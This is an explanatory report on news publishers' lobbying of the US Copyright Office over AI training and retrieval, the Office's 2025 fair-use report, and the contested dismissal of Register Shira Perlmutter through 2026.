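# The News/Media Alliance, the US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, and the dismissal of Shira Perlmutter

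## What news publishers asked of the Copyright Office, 2023 to early 2025

The News/Media Alliance is the main trade association of news and magazine publishers in the United States. From 2023 it pressed the US Copyright Office to state publicly that AI companies usually need permission to train their systems on journalism. The Office is part of the Library of Congress, and it registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. It gave its views on 9 May 2025, in the third part of its study of copyright and artificial intelligence (the Part 3 report). The next day the White House sent Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, notice of her dismissal.

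### The Alliance and the Office

The News/Media Alliance (2023) filed comments with the Office in October 2023. It said it had over 2,200 members, from the largest newspaper and magazine companies to small local papers and online-only outlets, and that they accounted for nearly 90 percent of daily newspaper circulation in the United States. Danielle Coffey, previously the Alliance's general counsel, became its president and chief executive on 1 June 2023 (News/Media Alliance, 2023). She signed the comments with Regan Smith, the new general counsel.

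The Alliance's members had been losing revenue long before chatbots appeared. US newspapers' revenue from circulation and advertising fell from $57.4 billion in 2003 to an estimated $20.6 billion in 2020. Generative AI developers then copied articles without paying, and the resulting products answered questions that readers might otherwise have taken to a publisher's website. Publishers also feared for their reputations. ChatGPT, for example, had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In its April 2025 talking points, the News/Media Alliance (2025) called the unpaid use of journalism "an existential threat" to the people who produce it.

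The Alliance first raised the matter with other agencies. It wrote to the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2020, and in February 2023 it told the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, that AI training often infringes copyright (News/Media Alliance, 2023). The Copyright Office was a more promising audience because it deals only with copyright. The Librarian of Congress appoints its head, the Register of Copyrights, a post Perlmutter had held since October 2020. On 30 August 2023 the Office opened its study by putting a list of questions to the public. It said in *Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023) that it would use the answers to advise Congress, inform its own regulations and offer information to the courts and the public.

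Courts decide whether a particular use is fair, and a report from the Office does not bind them. Judges may still follow the Office's reasoning where they find it thorough and consistent, an approach to agency opinions that dates to the Supreme Court's 1944 decision in *Skidmore v. Swift*. The Alliance was counting on judges to do so. Several lawsuits against AI companies were under way in different courts, appeals could take years, and many publishers could not afford to sue. A clear statement from the Office might lead AI companies to negotiate sooner.

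### Fair use, training and retrieval

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so copying an article without permission infringes unless a defence applies. The defence that matters here is fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act a judge weighs four factors, case by case:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Commercial copying counts against the copier. A transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original, counts in the copier's favour.
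2. **Nature of the work.** Creative writing gets stronger protection than material that is mostly factual or functional.
3. **Amount used.** The judge looks at how much the copier took, and whether it was the heart of the work.
4. **Market harm.** The judge considers the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

AI companies copy news both to train models and to answer users' questions, and the fair use factors can come out differently for each use. To train a model, a developer gathers a vast body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. This copying happens before any user asks a question, and one article is a tiny part of the whole. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a user's question triggers a search of outside sources. The system gives the model the question and the passages it finds, and the model writes its answer from those passages.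 This process copies a particular article, often one published that day, and the user may read the answer instead of visiting the article's page. Market harm is much easier to trace to the copying of one retrieved article than to the copying of one article among billions of training documents.

### Counting news in the training data

On 30 October 2023, the day it submitted its comments, the Alliance published a technical study of the datasets used to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Its analysts counted how many distinct web addresses from 16 domains, volunteered by members, appeared in each dataset. They compared Common Crawl, a huge and largely unsorted archive of the web that a nonprofit provides for free, with three smaller collections filtered or selected for training: C4, which Google made from Common Crawl, and OpenWebText and OpenWebText2,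 two public imitations of a dataset that OpenAI had built but not released.

The 16 domains made up 0.02 percent of Common Crawl and between 0.15 and 1.97 percent of the three selected collections. The Alliance reported that they were overrepresented by a factor of "over 5 to almost 100", lowest in C4 and highest in OpenWebText2. It also cited a Washington Post analysis in which news and media ranked third among source categories in C4 and supplied half of the ten largest sites. Coffey repeated these figures in a statement to the Senate in November 2023 as evidence that developers wanted journalism in particular. The Alliance cited the study again two and a half years later, in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026).

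The count is good evidence that publishers' articles were in the datasets and that selection raised their share. It is weaker evidence of why selection had that effect. OpenAI's original dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the high share of news in its imitations partly reflects what Reddit users like to share. The sample was also small and self-selected. The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) calls it "a representative sample", but the comments to the Office described it more carefully, as 16 volunteered domains that did not capture the full volume of publisher content. The count also covered only public datasets. Fortune (2023) pointed out when the study appeared that many developers do not disclose their training data, so nobody outside could be certain what a given commercial model had used.

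The count settles only the first step in the legal question, that somebody copied the articles. It cannot establish whether the copying was fair, because the number of addresses in a dataset doesn't measure a developer's purpose or lost sales. To address fairness, the Alliance separately tested outputs. Its analysts gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the opening of a Boston Globe investigation and told it to complete the article in the original wording. Measured in three-word sequences, 91.3 percent of the response overlapped with the real text. The result proves that the model had retained the article, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would see anything similar, because the analysts had designed the prompt to draw out as much repetition as possible.

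### The argument over fair use

AI developers had also sent the Office comments in the first round, and the News/Media Alliance (2023) replied to them on 6 December 2023. It quoted Google, Anthropic, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade groups, BSA and CCIA, all accepting that training involves making copies. Andreessen Horowitz wrote of "wholesale copying". The Alliance chose these passages as an opponent, but the copying would have been hard to deny, since OpenAI had already acknowledged it to the Patent and Trademark Office in 2019.

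The developers argued that this kind of copying does no wrong. CCIA pointed out that temporary copies in a computer's memory are a normal part of running any program. Anthropic explained that it copied text to analyse it statistically. Others described the copies as an intermediate step, or as "non-expressive", meaning that a machine processes the words and no reader enjoys them. The legal scholar Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025), a critic of the position, summarises it as the claim that the model learns only what copyright does not protect and, once trained, no longer contains or uses the works. The developers had the support of earlier US rulings that it was fair to copy software to reverse-engineer it, and to scan millions of library books to make them searchable.

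The Alliance's answer was mainly about the purpose of the copying. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, decided in May 2023, the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is unlikely to win on the first fair use factor without some other justification, such as commenting on the original. The Alliance argued that AI training had no such justification. Google had scanned books to give people information about those books, and the software companies had to copy code because they could not otherwise reach the functions inside it. The facts in a news article are already visible to anyone who reads it. The Alliance argued that a model needs the article's wording, because it calculates the next word from the choice and order of words.

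The developers and the Alliance were describing the same computation, but the developers held that nobody owns patterns in language, while the Alliance held that drawing patterns from the way journalists write uses their expression, even if the model never repeats a sentence. No court had ruled on generative AI training when the Alliance filed, and the older cases do not settle the question, because none involved a machine that produces new text for the same readers.

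The Alliance wrote less about the nature of the works and the amount taken. It said that news is creative enough to deserve protection because journalists choose, arrange and interpret facts. It also said that developers copy whole articles.

The Alliance claimed two kinds of market harm: chatbot answers take readers away from publishers, and unlicensed training deprives publishers of fees that developers would otherwise have paid. The lost-fee argument is well known to be circular, because a publisher is owed a fee only if the use needs a licence, which is the point in dispute. Courts have responded by counting only markets that are, in the words of a 1994 appeals court ruling against the oil company Texaco, "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Actual deals are therefore evidence of such a market, and the Alliance listed as many as it could. The strongest example was OpenAI's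 July 2023 agreement to license stories from the Associated Press. The generators the Alliance cited as running on licensed or open material, such as Adobe Firefly, made pictures or music rather than text.

### What the Alliance wanted the Office to conclude

In October 2023 the Alliance asked the Office to "clarify publicly" that using publishers' content for commercial AI training is likely to compete with their businesses and harm them, and that the law disfavours treating such use as fair use. By December it was urging the Office to issue "a clarion call to government and industry" that copying expressive media for commercial AI training "is not typically going to be a fair use". This request addressed the likely result of the whole fair use test, whereas the October one had addressed only how one factor, market harm, tends to count.

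The Alliance was asking a lot of an agency that does not decide cases. It acknowledged that fair use depends on the facts and that AI systems vary, and it used the word "typically" to allow for exceptions. But the Office would still have had to generalise about products it had not examined, while judges were hearing evidence about some of them.

The Alliance's other requests were more practical:

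- rules requiring developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used;
- support for voluntary licensing, including collective licences, and no government-imposed licence;
- a way to register a news website's articles in groups, since owners of US works must register before they can sue;
- backing for the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill meant to strengthen publishers' hand in negotiations with large platforms;
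- an official list of pirate sites that AI developers should not scrape.

The Office acted fastest on registration, proposing a group option for news websites in January 2024. In a submission to a House committee in June, the News/Media Alliance (2024) thanked Perlmutter for confirming that the rule would take effect that summer.

### The meeting on retrieval

By the spring of 2024, search engines and chatbots were drawing on live news pages, and the Alliance returned to the Copyright Office to discuss this. On 29 April, Smith and an outside consultant met eleven of the Office's staff by video. Smith wrote in the letter recording the meeting, the News/Media Alliance's *Summary of ex parte meeting* (2024), that the questions raised by retrieval "can and should be analyzed individually" from those raised by training.

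She had good reason to separate retrieval from training. The comparison with Google's book scanning is weakest for retrieval, because Google showed short snippets that pointed readers towards a book, while a chatbot can supply enough of an article that nobody needs to open it. News companies had also won cases against services that resemble retrieval. In 2013 the Associated Press defeated Meltwater, which sold its customers excerpts from news stories, and in 2018 Fox News defeated TVEyes, a service for searching and watching television clips. Even if the Office was unwilling to take a position on training, it could still side with publishers on retrieval.

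The Alliance presented screenshots of answers from Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI. One Perplexity answer referred to a paywalled Wall Street Journal article. A few chosen examples cannot show how common such answers were. To indicate the scale of the harm, the Alliance relied on a trade-press forecast that Google's AI search answers might cut publishers' search traffic by up to 60 percent and cost them up to $2 billion a year in advertising. Its argument about consent was stronger. Google let publishers withhold their pages from Gemini, but seemingly the only way to keep them out of AI search answers was to block Google's crawler, which would also damage their place in ordinary search results.

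### The ProRata licence

In March 2025, two months before the Part 3 report, the Alliance made its own licensing agreement with ProRata, a start-up founded the year before. ProRata's search product, Gist.AI, answers questions using publishers' articles. Under the terms the Alliance announced, ProRata's software identifies which articles contributed to an answer, and the company pays publishers half of all revenue from the product. Coffey called the agreement a model for the industry. McClatchy, The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review had already signed up with ProRata directly.

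The Alliance described the licence as voluntary and collective. According to its guidance for members, the licence is collective in that it is open to all of them, but each publisher that opts in signs its own contract with ProRata, on confidential terms, and can still make other deals. For a small newspaper with no licensing department, this removes most of the work of negotiating.

The ProRata deal also let the Alliance show the Office that an AI company could license news from many publishers at once. It was limited evidence of a market, because half the revenue of a product still in testing might be very little money. ProRata was also paying to use articles in answers, so the deal was better evidence of a market for retrieval than for training data.

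## The report of 9 May 2025 and the Alliance's qualified praise

On 9 May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which gave the Alliance part of what it wanted. The Office declined to call AI training generally fair or generally unfair, and expected some uses to qualify as fair use and others not to. It was firmer about retrieval from news sites, and acknowledged that it was entering "uncharted territory" on market harm. The Office said it had released this version because Congress and others had been asking for it, and that it expected no substantive changes before the final one.

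### From the newspaper's website to the chatbot's answer

An invented example shows where the copying happens. Suppose the Millbrook Courier, a small local newspaper, spends three months proving that the county water authority hid high lead readings, then publishes the story for its subscribers. An AI developer scrapes the article and trains a model on it. Later, the developer's chatbot summarises the article for a resident who asks whether the water is safe.

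To build its dataset, the developer downloads the article, converts it to another format and filters it along with millions of others. The U.S. Copyright Office found that these steps clearly involve the right of reproduction, even if the developer later deletes the dataset. The Office thought that knowingly using articles taken from behind paywalls without permission should count against fair use, but should not decide the question by itself.

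Developers make more copies during training, when they move the dataset to faster storage and feed it to the model in batches. The finished model may also contain a copy. Developers had told the Office that such memorisation was rare, and OpenAI called it "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study that put the rate for one model at about one percent. The Office replied that even one percent might not be trivial, since that model's training data contained more than 200 million documents. It reasoned, citing the Alliance's comments, that if a model can reproduce a work that is not in the prompt, the work must exist in some form in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

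As a result, a company that downloads and copies somebody else's model could also infringe, but only if the model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression. The Courier might struggle to show this, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, such as a wire story reprinted on hundreds of sites, than a local exclusive.

The chatbot's answer requires another copy of the article, whether the system fetches the article from the web when the resident asks or finds it in a database that the developer filled earlier. The Office left the question of who is liable for infringing answers to a later part of its study.

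### When training is transformative

The Office followed the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision and judged the copying by what the developer meant to do with the model. It said that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". Such a model can translate emails or correct grammar, uses very different from the purpose of any one article in the dataset. This was probably the report's most useful finding for AI developers.

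How transformative the training is depends on the product. The Office placed training for research, or for closed systems that do tasks such as content moderation, at the most transformative end of the range, and training on images from an animated series to generate its characters at the least transformative end. It described training a model on particular kinds of work to make new ones for the same audience as "at best, modestly transformative". The Office's example was music, but the reasoning would also apply to a model trained on newspapers to write local news.

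Developers can strengthen their fair use argument with guardrails, such as filters that reject requests for copyrighted text or block the text before it reaches the user. The Office counted guardrails in developers' favor under two of the fair use factors. A system that cannot supply the original works is less able to serve the same purpose as those works, and copying whole works is easier to justify if the public sees little or none of the text. Both points assume that the guardrails work, which the parties to current lawsuits disputed. Meta argued in one case that nobody could get more than one percent of any work out of its Llama model, and music publishers argued in another that users could easily evade Anthropic's guardrails.

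The Office also rejected two of the developers' broadest arguments. The first was that training is "non-expressive". The Office replied that language models absorb how writers choose and arrange words across whole documents. The Alliance had argued much the same in 2023. The second was that training is fair because people also learn by reading. The Office pointed out that wanting to learn does not entitle a student to copy every book in the library.

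The Office considered retrieval separately because a retrieval system selects individual works relevant to the user's question. It concluded that retrieval is "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to summarise or abridge works "such as news articles", rather than provide links. It noted that news publishers were especially concerned about retrieval, and cited the Alliance's letter about their meeting in April 2024.

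This statement was helpful to publishers, but cautious. The Office did not say what should happen when an answer both summarises an article and links to it. Some of the precedents it cited also differed from the chatbot case. In 1999, for example, an appeals court ruled against a company that produced abstracts of Japanese news articles, but most of those abstracts were direct translations, so a chatbot that rewrites what it retrieves has a better defence.

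### Three kinds of market harm

The Office expected the first and fourth factors, purpose and market harm, to carry considerable weight. It recognised three kinds of market harm: lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities. The Courier could suffer all three from the use of a single article.

The Courier loses a sale if somebody uses the copy instead of paying for the original. This could happen if the model had memorised the story and readers could easily get the text out of it, but the Courier is more likely to lose the sale to a summary. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that users will not pay for a work if a retrieval-based answer meets their need for it. Courts also consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so the Courier could point to the effect of many chatbots answering many such questions and would not have to rely on one lost subscriber.

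Copyright does not cover facts, which makes it harder for a newspaper to claim harm. In the Google Books case, the appeals court accepted that a short extract might cost a book a sale by giving a reader the one fact they needed, but held that copyright does not protect against that loss. The Office mentioned this only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for news. If the chatbot tells the resident only that the lead level was three times the legal limit, the Courier may lose a reader without suffering any harm that copyright law recognises. The paper has a much stronger claim if the chatbot retells the story in the reporter's order and with much of the reporter's wording.

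Market dilution can occur even if the chatbot repeats nothing from the Courier. Suppose other people use the trained model to publish hundreds of cheap articles about water safety in Millbrook. The articles don't copy the original story, but they compete with it for readers and advertising and make it harder to find. Under the dilution theory, this counts as market harm because the developer copied the Courier's work to build a system that produces competing material of the same kind. The Office extended the theory to imitations of a writer's style, even though copyright does not protect style as such.

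The Office gave two main examples of dilution. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones on which the model was trained. On music streaming services, AI-generated songs can take a share of the royalties that would otherwise go to musicians. As a real case of the second, the Office cited a man indicted over more than $10 million in royalties from fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows that AI songs can take money from a royalty pool, but it is poor evidence that listeners want them, because the streaming was fraudulent.

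The Office gave no example of dilution from news, where the theory may apply unevenly. A model trained on old newspapers cannot discover hidden readings of lead in water. Somebody has to report them first, so retrieval threatens an exclusive more than dilution does. A model can more easily replace recipes, travel guides and general explanations of how lead gets into water.

The third kind of harm is the licensing fee that the developer did not pay. Like the courts, the Office counted only licensing markets that exist or are reasonably likely to develop. It found that such markets existed for some kinds of work and some kinds of training. It thought developers could license most easily from owners such as national news outlets, stock photography companies, record companies and film studios. It also cited a July 2024 Forbes article that described news as the most active area for individual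 deals.

The Courier is not a national outlet, and a developer might spend more negotiating with it than its archive is worth. The Office allowed for such cases, saying that if the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work prove insurmountable, there is no functioning market to harm and the fourth factor may favour fair use. A collective licence could therefore bring in money for a small paper and also help it in court, as evidence that developers could have paid.

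### The objections to market dilution

AI companies and advocates of broad fair use had objected in comments filed in 2023, and the Office answered many of their objections in the report. Meta accepted that generative AI might in theory produce works "of the same type" as the originals, but argued that such competition does not count under the fourth factor. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, the 1992 decision that allowed a company to copy a console maker's code to make compatible games. Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, could think of no case that had measured market harm so broadly. Scenario, an AI company, warned that a test based on competition with a whole class of works could effectively ban the technology.

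The Office answered Meta and Authors Alliance by pointing out that the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting the kind of effect. It added that the speed and scale at which AI systems produce material pose a serious risk of diluting the markets for works like those they were trained on. Elsewhere, it distinguished the software cases much as the Alliance had in 2023. It reasoned that training a model on songs so that it can produce similar songs does more than remove a technical obstacle. The Office did not answer Scenario's warning directly, but it treated dilution as one consideration among several and expected some training to be fair use.

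The argument from the statute is less conclusive than the Office suggested. Section 107 refers to the effect on the market for "the copyrighted work", and the developers argued that a court should look at that work and not at its genre. Causation is also a problem, because leaving the Courier's article out of the training data would make no noticeable difference to the model. It is therefore hard to say that copying this article produced the many competing works. The Office's best response is the rule about widespread conduct, which lets a court consider the effect of copying all such articles together. But courts had developed that rule for uses that replace the original, and it was an open question whether it also covered competition from works that copy nothing.

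Andreessen Horowitz objected that requiring licences would lead to royalties of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only the largest technology companies could pay. The Office agreed that licensing is easier for companies with more money, but thought that competition problems were a matter for antitrust law. Developers also pointed to the public benefits of AI. The Office found strong claims to public benefit on both sides, but none that would change the fair use balance.

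### What the Alliance welcomed and what it regretted

The News/Media Alliance responded the same day. Coffey called the report "an important and timely recognition" of copyright owners' rights, and said it made "a compelling case that AI companies must rein in their excesses". But she would have preferred "a stronger conclusion on training of news media content".

The Alliance quoted the Office accurately on retrieval, keeping the words "less likely" and the qualification that the copying may infringe "absent a license or other defense". Its statement that training "can" lead a model to retain valuable content is also fair, but it left out the dispute about how often this memorisation happens.

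The Alliance was less exact about market harm. The Office had written that copying works for AI training "threatens significant potential harm" to their market or value. The Alliance quoted this finding but said that it applied "in many cases" and to large language models, which was slightly narrower than what the Office had written. On licensing, the Alliance went slightly further than the Office's summary, which said that where licences are available or feasible, "this consideration will disfavor fair use under the fourth factor". The Alliance said that the fourth factor itself will disfavour fair use. The Office had come close to saying this a few pages earlier, so the paraphrase is defensible, but the Alliance omitted the Office's point that the factor may favour developers where licensing is impossible.

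The statement left out more about transformative use. According to the Alliance, the Office "declined to make definitive statements" on the subject and noted that one model may serve both transformative and non-transformative purposes. The statement did not mention that the Office thought training general-purpose models would often be transformative, or that it had rejected the "non-expressive" argument, which was a clear success for publishers. It also did not mention market dilution by name.

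Coffey's regret about training is easy to understand, since the Alliance had asked the Office in 2023 to say that copying expressive media for commercial training is not typically fair use. The Office came closest in a sentence quoted in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI and Copyright* (2025), where it wrote that the commercial use of "vast troves" of works to make expressive content that competes with them, especially after illegal access, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". Publishers could argue that this describes AI companies' use of news, but the Office did not apply it to news or to any particular company. It could hardly have done so without deciding facts that were before the courts in dozens of lawsuits. News would also have been an awkward subject for a general rule, because the second fair use factor gives factual writing less protection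 than fiction.

The Alliance also regretted that the report's conclusion on guardrails was not broader, because it wanted to push developers to behave more responsibly. It said that, in its experience, most models did not consistently have adequate protections against "competitive uses for professional content", but it gave no evidence for this claim in the statement. It was also asking for more than the guardrails the Office had mostly discussed, which prevent a system from reproducing protected text but would not stop it from writing an original article that competes with a newspaper's.

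### Licensing without government intervention

The Alliance called itself "a champion of voluntary licensing" and said it was premature to consider regulatory intervention in licensing markets. It cited publishers' early deals with AI companies and the collective licence it had recently offered its members, the agreement with ProRata. In its earlier comments it had argued that a voluntary collective licence could bring small publishers together and reduce the cost of negotiating, as long as publishers remained free to make individual deals.

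The Alliance had opposed a compulsory licence, which would let AI companies use articles without consent as long as they paid a fee and met certain conditions. Publishers would lose the power to refuse, and probably much of their power over the price. Asking for such a licence would also weaken a publisher's legal claim to have lost licensing fees. Congress has usually created compulsory licences where it thought the market could not work, so the publisher would be conceding that voluntary licensing had failed.

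The Alliance supported some kinds of government help. In 2023 it had asked the Office to back the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill on bargaining with platforms, and had said that an antitrust exemption for collective bargaining might be useful. In May 2025 it was probably objecting to the government setting terms.

The Office largely shared this preference. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it would reserve compulsory licences for clear market failure. The Office also observed that such licences are hard to remove once an industry depends on them. But it was less confident than the Alliance that voluntary deals would be enough. It found that these deals may be workable where developers want valuable material they can license in bulk, or where there are few owners. It said the market's growth did not prove that licensing could meet every training need, and that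 if gaps remained, "alternative solutions may be needed".

### Other first reactions

Lawyers who advise companies on both sides found points in the report that favoured each. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025), in *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use*, thought the Office had made clear that certain uses could not be fair. The law firm Mintz (2025) emphasised that the Office had drawn no broad conclusions and had made the outcome depend on the works, their source, the purpose and the controls on outputs. Both descriptions are accurate, but the uses that the Office most clearly condemned combined several facts that weighed against fair use, such as pirated sources and unrestricted competing output, so a developer that had avoided some of them could not tell from the report whether it was safe.

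The trade press also described the Alliance's response inconsistently. One MediaPost article said the Office had "fallen short" and quoted Coffey's wish for a stronger conclusion. Another, *News Media Alliance Applauds U.S. Copyright Office's Report On Gen AI Training*, described the response as "strong support".

The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade association, was more reserved. Its *MPA Statement on U.S. Copyright Office's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 12 May, welcomed the Office's recognition that fair use must be decided case by case, an approach that had not fully satisfied the Alliance. The association said that copyright law could encourage both creativity and AI innovation. It did not mention market harm, retrieval or licensing, although it had argued in its comments to the Office that none of the developers' precedents involved the wholesale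 copying of expressive works to build a model that generates more of them. The statement also praised the Office's "expert guidance for more than a century", two days after the White House had dismissed Perlmutter.

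## Perlmutter's dismissal and the response to it

President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress who had appointed Perlmutter, the day before the Office released the Part 3 report. The White House dismissed Perlmutter the day after the release. She sued, and a court order has protected her position since September 2025 while the case continues. The Alliance seems to have made no public statement about her dismissal.

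### From 8 to 22 May 2025

Trump dismissed Hayden in a two-sentence email on Thursday 8 May. Under the Library's internal rules, her deputy, Robert Newlen, became acting Librarian. The Office released a pre-publication version of the report late the next afternoon. The copyright lawyer Aaron Moss (2025) pointed out in *Five Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Controversial New AI Report* that the Office does not normally issue such versions.

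On Saturday 10 May a White House personnel official emailed Perlmutter that she had lost her post. The Office confirmed the email in a statement that Fortune (2025) reported the next day. Newlen told the Library's staff about the dismissal and promised "to keep everyone informed", according to a Washington Post article quoted on the library news site infoDOCKET (2025).

The administration said that Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, was now acting Librarian, and that he had chosen Paul Perkins, a Justice Department lawyer, as acting Register. On Monday 12 May Perkins and a colleague, Brian Nieves, arrived at the Library with paperwork for their new jobs. Staff refused to recognise their authority and someone called the Capitol Police, but the two men left without incident.

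Perlmutter filed suit in the federal district court in Washington on 22 May. The defendants were Blanche, Perkins, two White House personnel officials, the Executive Office of the President and Trump.

### Whether the report caused the dismissal

On the day of the dismissal, Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, blamed it on the report. In the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Morelle's Statement on Abrupt Firing of Shira Perlmutter, Register of Copyrights* (2025), he said it was "surely no coincidence" that Trump had acted less than a day after Perlmutter "refused to rubber-stamp Elon Musk's efforts" to train AI models on copyrighted works.

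Musk had an interest in the matter. Axios' *Trump administration fires top U.S. copyright official* (2025) noted that he owned the AI company xAI and was about to leave DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body. Several AI companies were also lobbying the administration to declare that training on copyrighted works was lawful. But Morelle produced no document or witness connecting the report with the dismissal, and no evidence that anyone had asked Perlmutter to approve Musk's plans. The White House's two-sentence email to Perlmutter gave no reason for dismissing her.

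Moss thought it more likely that the Office had "raced to release the report" before new leaders could delay or derail it. Hayden had lost her job the day before, which fits this explanation, as does the unusual pre-publication format. The Office itself had cited demand from Congress and others as its reason. Moss cited no inside source, so he, like Morelle, was inferring a motive from the timing.

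Moss and Morelle could both be right. The Office may have published early because it expected a change of leadership, and the White House may then have dismissed Perlmutter because of what she had published. But Morelle's evidence was mostly the timing, and it is much weaker if Moss is right, because the report and the dismissal would then have come close together whether or not the White House cared about AI training.

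Hayden's dismissal also makes it less likely that the report was the only cause, because the administration had begun to replace the Library's leaders before the report came out. The administration named a replacement almost immediately, so MediaPost's suggestion that the White House might simply have been cutting staff is hard to believe.

Perlmutter later alleged in her lawsuit that Trump had removed her because he disagreed with her advice to Congress. An appeals court took the allegation into account when it ruled for her in September 2025 but did not decide whether it was true. Morelle's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

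### What the Alliance and other groups said

Web searches found no statement by the Alliance on the dismissal. Coffey made her comments of 9 May the day before Perlmutter was dismissed, though they are easy to mistake for a reaction because MediaPost printed them next to the news.

The Alliance may still have signed a joint letter or a brief in Perlmutter's case. In its 2024 submission to a House committee, it mentioned an earlier joint letter, signed with the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and others, that supported the new registration option for news websites (News/Media Alliance, 2024). Its apparent silence in May 2025 is not evidence that it approved of the dismissal or that it objected in private.

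The Alliance's work with the Office on registration suggests that the two organisations were on good terms in 2024, but it doesn't help to establish the Alliance's position on the May 2025 dismissal either. The Alliance filed comments on the proposed registration rule on 20 February 2024. When the Office adopted the rule that summer, the Alliance welcomed it and said it would keep working with the Office to make other kinds of online content easier to register.

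Other groups did speak out. On 13 May the Authors Guild (2025), which represents writers, called the dismissal "unprecedented and unlawful" and urged congressional leaders to reverse it. It described Perkins as a lawyer with "no apparent copyright expertise" and said the administration did not appear to have consulted any member of Congress. The next day it added a petition asking Congress to reinstate Perlmutter.

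The Guild's main objection was that the White House was interfering with an agency that advises Congress. It did not claim that the report had caused the dismissal. It quoted Morelle on the powers of Congress but left out his accusation about Musk.

The American Library Association called the dismissal "unlawful" in the title of its response, and the American Federation of Musicians issued a statement on X. *Information Community Reacts to Firing of Register of Copyrights* (2025), published in June by the standards body NISO, described dismay among many librarians, including some concerned about AI training.

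Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had previously accused the Office of favouring copyright owners, called the dismissal "clearly illegal" and insisted that Perlmutter was still the Register. A group could disagree with the Office about copyright and still object to the White House taking control of it, so the Alliance's view of the dismissal cannot be inferred from its qualified praise for the report.

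### Who may remove a Register

Perlmutter argues that only a lawfully appointed Librarian of Congress can remove a Register, because the Librarian appoints the Register. She also argues that Blanche was not lawfully appointed. The administration had relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president fill certain vacant posts temporarily. Perlmutter says the Act applies only to executive agencies, and that the Library belongs to the legislative branch.

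*Copyright Cases*, published by the Copyright Alliance, a separate organisation that represents copyright owners, sets out the government's three main answers. The government argues that the Library counts as an executive agency under the Act, so Blanche's appointment was valid. It also argues that the Constitution allows the president to name an acting Librarian even if the Act does not apply, and that Trump could dismiss Perlmutter himself even if Blanche's appointment was invalid.

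The dispute is hard to settle because the Register advises Congress but also issues regulations and decides applications to register copyrights. The advisory work supports Perlmutter's view of the job. The government told the appeals court that the other duties mean a Register "plainly exercises executive powers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025). The Librarian's position is similarly mixed, because the Librarian is nominated by the president but heads an institution that serves Congress.

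The early rulings depended mostly on a narrower issue, whether Perlmutter had shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. She had to show this to win a temporary order. She warned that Justice Department officials could gain access to confidential research for members of Congress, and to unpublished manuscripts and software submitted for registration. She also said the dispute was delaying the fourth and last part of the AI study, on liability for what AI systems produce. The government replied that most of these injuries were not hers to complain about.

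Moss also pointed out a direct risk to news publishers, who need registration certificates before they can sue. Under the Copyright Act, the Register issues these certificates, so it was unclear whether they would be valid if nobody lawfully held the post.

On 28 May and again on 30 July 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly refused to restore Perlmutter to her post. He found that a court could reinstate her later if she won, and that she had not shown the Office would suffer permanent damage in the meantime. In August he refused to protect her position during her appeal.

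The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed. On 10 September it voted 2-1 to bar the administration from interfering with her work as Register while the appeal continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* lists three features that the majority considered unusual:

- Perlmutter alleged that the president had removed a legislative official because he disagreed with her advice to Congress.
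- Her removal was probably unlawful.
- She did not seem to have exercised substantial executive power.

The majority decided only whether Perlmutter needed protection during the appeal, so its view of the law was provisional. The full appeals court declined to rehear the matter on 1 October, and later that month the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

In November the Supreme Court put off its decision until it had ruled on two other dismissals, although Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the government's request immediately. The Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held that presidents can remove members of agency boards despite laws that protect them. In *Trump v. Cook* it held that members of the Federal Reserve's board must receive at least some process before they are removed.

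The next day the Supreme Court refused, in two unsigned sentences, to suspend the order protecting Perlmutter. It said this was "not a ruling on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) called the decision a rare loss for the administration in its efforts to dismiss officials.

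Neither *Slaughter* nor *Cook* concerned the Library of Congress, so the lower courts still have to decide what kind of officer the Register is. *Slaughter* will probably help the government a great deal if they treat her as an executive official, but it should matter much less if they treat her as a legislative one. On 31 July both sides filed briefs on the two rulings in the district court, where each had already asked Kelly to decide the whole case without a trial.

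In the appeals court, the administration argued that the *Cook* ruling did not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office during her challenge, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The last briefs were due by 30 October 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

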